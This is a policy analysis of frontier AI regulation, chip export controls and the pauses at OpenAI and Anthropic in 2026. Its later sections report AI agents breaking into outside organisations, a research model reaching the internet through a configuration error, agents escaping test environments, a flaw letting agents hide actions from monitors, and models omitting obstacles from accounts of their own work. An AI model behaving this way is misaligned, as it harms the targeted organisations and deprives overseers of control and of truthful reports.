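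China has the strictest control on release. Before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, this filing works like an approval. A technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions the model should refuse. Many of the questions it should refuse concern politically forbidden content rather than catastrophic risks.

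The rules have delayed at least one well-known product. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators cleared it. Baidu would have spent some of those five months on ordinary testing anyway. The rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so it can train a model and use it internally without filing.

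### Europe's first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

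In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had briefed it before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

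Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case may depend on whether the Act covers internal testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument looks stronger for a model already on sale in Europe, whose provider has continuing duties, than for one no customer has used. If the companies establish that internal testing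 is exempt, the Act will cover internal use much less than its supporters hope.

Even a successful case will depend heavily on what the companies disclose. An open letter summarised by Uuk and signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about computing power and test results.

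No developer appears to have said since August that it was withholding a frontier model from Europe because of the AI Act. Earlier cases had other causes. In July 2024, Meta kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, but its dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU that year because of an EU competition law. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the US export order.

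Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that companies should not put a system on the market if they themselves call it very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission has not used its powers to enforce that view.

### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Several promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 now have a counterpart in law.

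| Promise | Legal duty | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California since 2026; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Its thresholds and safeguards |
| Assess a model's risks | EU for systemic-risk models; California for large developers | Largely, which results are acceptable |
| Explain how outsiders take part | California requires disclosure; Illinois requires audits from 2028 | Whether outsiders test the model itself, in most cases |
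| Stop if the risks are too high | None in the three states, unless the company's legal framework says so | Whether to make such a promise |

The EU comes closer to the last promise through its Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while Meta has refused to sign (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Mistral had not published its Seoul framework by December 2025, but the Code requires it to give the AI Office a framework if it has a systemic-risk model.

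Much of this legislation was under way before the Seoul summit, which suggests that the summits did not produce it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. China's rules took effect 11 weeks before the first summit, at Bletchley Park. California's SB 53 followed the governor's veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill introduced three months before Seoul. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and the state's own findings trace SB 53 to an expert group that the governor set up.

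Those findings do show how voluntary practice helped the legislation. California's legislators wrote that the major developers already published frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Anthropic supported the bill. The Seoul commitments spread the practice to more companies, which probably made it harder to argue that a legal requirement was unworkable. They were one of several influences, and the laws might well have passed without them.

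One state's influence on another is easier to see. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

The US still has no federal statute on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It would be much stricter than the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Breaking an order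 could cost $10 million a day per violation.

The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, and developers could challenge them in court. This limit might have prevented an order like the one against Anthropic in June, though the government cited foreign military intelligence in that case, not catastrophic risk.

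As introduced, the bill was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November, Trahan's office released a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

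Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one national standard because differing rules are costly, especially for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects to an earlier proposal to freeze state laws for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The cost argument looks weak so far for frontier laws, since the three states use similar definitions and exempt smaller companies from most duties.

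Formal attempts to override state laws have made little progress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these federal actions is a statute.

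Pressure on state legislatures has been more effective at weakening or blocking AI laws. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's frontier bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

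The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by President Trump.

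## How much does policy slow the leading laboratories?

US government action delayed the release of leading models twice in 2026, once by 18 days and once by up to 13, but there is no good evidence that it slowed research by more than a few days. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own training for longer than that after their models broke into other organisations' systems, but no government ordered them to. Export controls on chips may have helped American laboratories slightly by leaving more chips for them to buy.

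### Where the refused chips go

The effect of blocking a sale depends on whether the chipmaker could have produced more. Suppose factories can make 100 chips a month, American buyers want 110 and Chinese buyers want 30. Without controls, the chipmaker might sell 80 to the Americans and 20 to the Chinese. With controls, it sells all 100 to the Americans. Total production is the same either way, but the leading laboratories get more of the chips. If the factories could make 200 a month, the Americans would get their 110 with or without controls, so the controls would only reduce production.

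The market in 2026 looks like the first case. On 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department released its rule on rented chips, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that "with demand far exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that she said the rule would not reduce total revenue because of the backlog of orders for Nvidia's newest chips. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the rule could reduce the company's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Both could be right if Jefferies counted the sales Nvidia would lose and Kress also counted the waiting orders that would replace them.

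Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia's accounts support her. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), quarterly revenue had risen 103% in a year. Licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of it. Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips* reports that China had once provided roughly a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The company therefore kept growing despite losing most of a very large market.

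Some chips meant for Southeast Asian companies may already be going to American-owned data centres in the region. In late November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had put orders from data-centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia on hold. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) adds that American-owned operators appear to be exempt. One source called the freeze a stopgap until the government explains how to get licences, so some orders may resume.

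Nvidia cannot always find another buyer quickly for refused chips. It had to write off unsold H20s, and H200s are reportedly sitting unused in Hong Kong.

The gain for American laboratories is probably small. Jefferies' forecast equals 10 to 14% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at their current annual rate, and a smaller share of next year's, because Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75%. Suppose the leading laboratories ended up with 10% more computing power. If their effective computing power would otherwise grow 15-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of China's lag, they would get ahead by

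ln 1.1 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.035 years, or about 13 days

That would be a one-time gain, and 10% is a high estimate because many of the chips would go to cloud companies with other customers.

The controls could also slow the leaders indirectly. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* warns that the controls raise American companies' costs and may reduce their market share abroad, which would eventually leave less money for chip research. This is not a pressing problem, since Nvidia made $65 billion in profit in a single quarter. Chinese retaliation might be a pressing problem. China's commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" after the November rule but did not say what they would be.

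### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company shut down the service that ran its training containers, which are closed-off workspaces where a model can run code. It also stopped its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

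OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer.

Forkast calls OpenAI's Astra delay the first time a frontier laboratory has stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says more cautiously that it may be the first public example of a laboratory slowing a model because of cyber concerns. The cautious wording seems better, because a company could have paused a run earlier without telling anyone.

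Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's other research and customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is very little for a company that spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

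The new monitoring adds about 20% overhead and may slow OpenAI more than the investigation did. If it covered everything, the same chips would do only 83% as much useful work, and by the same formula OpenAI would fall about 25 days behind where it would have been. The actual delay should be shorter, because much of the company's work is not monitored this way. The monitoring may also cause small stoppages, because staff are expected to pause a job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

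Over the weekend of 19–20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the safeguards added after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, so its researchers also temporarily lost their best AI assistants.

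The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training without internet access. It announced this only on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

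METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October the groups had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

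Anthropic disclosed similar trouble in late July, when it said its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the pause did not stop its model development for long. It is less clear when the outside cyber evaluations resumed.

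In late September, OpenAI also abandoned a nearly finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had reportedly planned to release in October. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

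Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. They waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on which October date had been planned. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 left obstacles out of its accounts of its own work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. The omissions sound much like one of the reasons OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1. OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2's refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. It had been willing to give up GPT-6.1 over safety, but it released GPT-6.2 without waiting until the model was free of similar faults.

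GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning it can help improve AI systems. Before expanding the model's use among its staff, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better and built a central system that can stop the model's tasks. These steps may have slowed internal use somewhat, but there is no public figure for the delay.

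### How long the known delays were

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Recent estimates have this length doubling about every four months (122 days). At that pace, an 18-day delay is about 0.15 of a doubling (18 ÷ 122), enough time for task length to grow by about 11%.

| Delay in 2026 | Cause | Length | Share of a four-month doubling | What it affected |
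|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Government order | 18 days for Fable 5, 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | 0.15 | Release, and internal use by foreign staff |
| GPT-5.6, June to July | Government request | Up to 13 days | 0.11 | Release |
| A long-running OpenAI model, July | Security problems in internal tests | Not known | – | Internal use |
| OpenAI's latest models, summer | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | 0.11 | Some training |
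| OpenAI's largest planned run, summer | The break-in and new security rules | More than two weeks, until 28 August | Over 0.11 | Training |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September | Threshold in OpenAI's framework | Part of 27 days | Under 0.22 | Some training, internal use and release |
| Some Anthropic models, summer | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | – | Some training and outside cyber tests |
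| OpenAI's frontier models, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | 0.09 | Training and internal use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn | Failed the company's own standards | About 17 to 47 days until its replacement | 0.14 to 0.39 | Release |

Only the first two delays came from a government. All the others were company decisions, although fear of new regulation may have influenced them.

The delays in the table add up to several months, but that total means little because several of them overlapped. OpenAI's training pause, the hold on its largest run and the extra security for Astra all fell within about six weeks, and some of the same engineers probably worked on all three. OpenAI's two main training pauses didn't overlap, and together they lasted 25 days, or 0.2 of a doubling. That is an upper limit on the direct loss, since other research continued.

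Delaying a model's release also doesn't necessarily delay progress, since the company's researchers can use the finished model while customers wait for it. A pause in training can slow progress without immediately affecting customers, because the company keeps selling its existing model. Customers notice only months later, when the next model is late or weaker than it would have been.

A delay at one company doesn't hold up the others. While OpenAI paused twice and dropped a release, Anthropic and Google both passed its September model. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) gives mid-November scores from the research firm Artificial Analysis of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 when it came out. The frontier as a whole would slow down only if the leading companies paused at roughly the same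 time.

### Limits that have nothing to do with AI policy

Shortages probably slow the leading laboratories much more than the government does. At the end of October, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for future parts and factory capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. It attributed the increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Nvidia would be unlikely to commit so much money years ahead if it expected memory to be easy to get.

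Nobody has measured how much faster AI would advance if the supply of computing power were unlimited. If the leading laboratories could immediately use twice the computing power they can get today, then by the same formula the shortage is holding them back by ln 2 ÷ ln 15 years, or about three months. The doubling is an arbitrary assumption, but it is plausible with demand for Nvidia's products "far exceeding supply".

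Electricity supply limits how quickly buyers can start using new chips, and building a large data centre takes far longer than any of the delays in the table. The US government has mostly tried to ease this limit, for example by speeding up permits in July 2025. On balance, US policy could therefore speed up the leading laboratories.

Money is also a limit, because the laboratories rely on investors to pay for computing power long before customers do. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027. Anthropic was days away from its own listing. Both could apparently still raise very large sums, so capital seems to be a weaker limit than memory for now, though that could change quickly if investors lost confidence.

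### Has the frontier slowed down?

Frontier AI development has sped up by the usual measures. The top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 126 in March 2023 to 142 in December 2024, or about 9 points a year. It then rose to 167 by September 2026, or about 14 points a year. The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In recent estimates, it doubles about every four months.

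A new training method is a more likely cause of the acceleration than the end of Order 14110 in January 2025. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to around April 2024, when the order was still in force, and the order only required developers to report information. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that models could do much better on hard problems if they learned to reason at length before answering.

The figures are even less useful for judging the chip controls, which began in October 2022, five months before GPT-4. The index therefore covers no useful period before the controls. METR's series goes back further and shows faster progress after they began. This is evidence against the controls having severely slowed the leaders, but it doesn't show that they caused the acceleration.

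Small delays wouldn't show up on the index. At 14 points a year, an 18-day delay amounts to 0.7 points, while the margin of error on a single model's score can be about three points. A delay would have to last around 11 weeks to exceed that margin. METR's measure is no better, because its current tasks are too short to measure the best models of 2026 reliably.

Progress continued after the summer. In OpenAI's own test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra eleven weeks earlier. It might have done better without the pauses, but there is no comparable model that OpenAI kept training through September to check this against.

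### Do the controls start a race or buy time?

The chip controls could also affect how fast the leading laboratories want to go. Critics argue that the controls turn AI into a contest between nations. In their view, once Washington treats chips as something to keep from an enemy, Beijing has more reason to spend heavily on catching up. American politicians can then reject limits at home by saying that China would overtake the United States, and the companies go faster.

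Supporters reply that the contest exists anyway and that a longer lead gives American laboratories time to be cautious. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind, American laboratories could spend two months on safety and still be five months ahead. The American Action Forum makes part of this case, arguing that controls can slow China without stopping it and so preserve American leadership. It also cites Western controls on technology exports during the Cold War, which delayed the Soviet bloc but did not stop it from getting the technology. If the chip controls work the same way, the lead will eventually shrink, and American laboratories will have to use it fairly soon.

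The argument that the US is in a race with China describes politicians better than it describes companies. Trump cites China as a reason not to slow down, but OpenAI's main rivals in the autumn of 2026 were Anthropic and Google, which had just overtaken it on some tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. These companies would be competing for the same customers even if the US had never restricted chip exports.

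OpenAI's two training pauses used up only about an eighth of the US's seven-month lead over China. But OpenAI attributed the pauses to the security incidents, not to that lead, and resumed training once it was satisfied with the repairs. A single company also can't safely slow down by the full length of the national lead, because its American competitors would pass it long before a Chinese one did. Anthropic's current scaling policy similarly makes most promises of delay depend on what rivals are doing. To use the lead for safety, the main American laboratories would have to slow down together, by agreement or by law.

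Some leaders of the laboratories have said they want to pace development. In a podcast on 28 July, Sam Altman said OpenAI might need to do so. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on pace, and international cooperation. Altman said he agreed. Amodei would have had little reason to write the essay if he thought that the export controls, the June order and the state laws were already keeping progress to a safe speed.

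Both companies have other interests in rules on pacing, which would also bind their competitors and, by slowing the race, lower their costs. Their commitments so far are modest. Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let in the evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match. Having evaluators present doesn't slow a training run, though they could find a reason to stop one.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example, like the pauses at OpenAI, is evidence that companies sometimes hold back. Relying on such restraint is less convincing as a plan, because it depends on every company noticing its own problems in time. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July.
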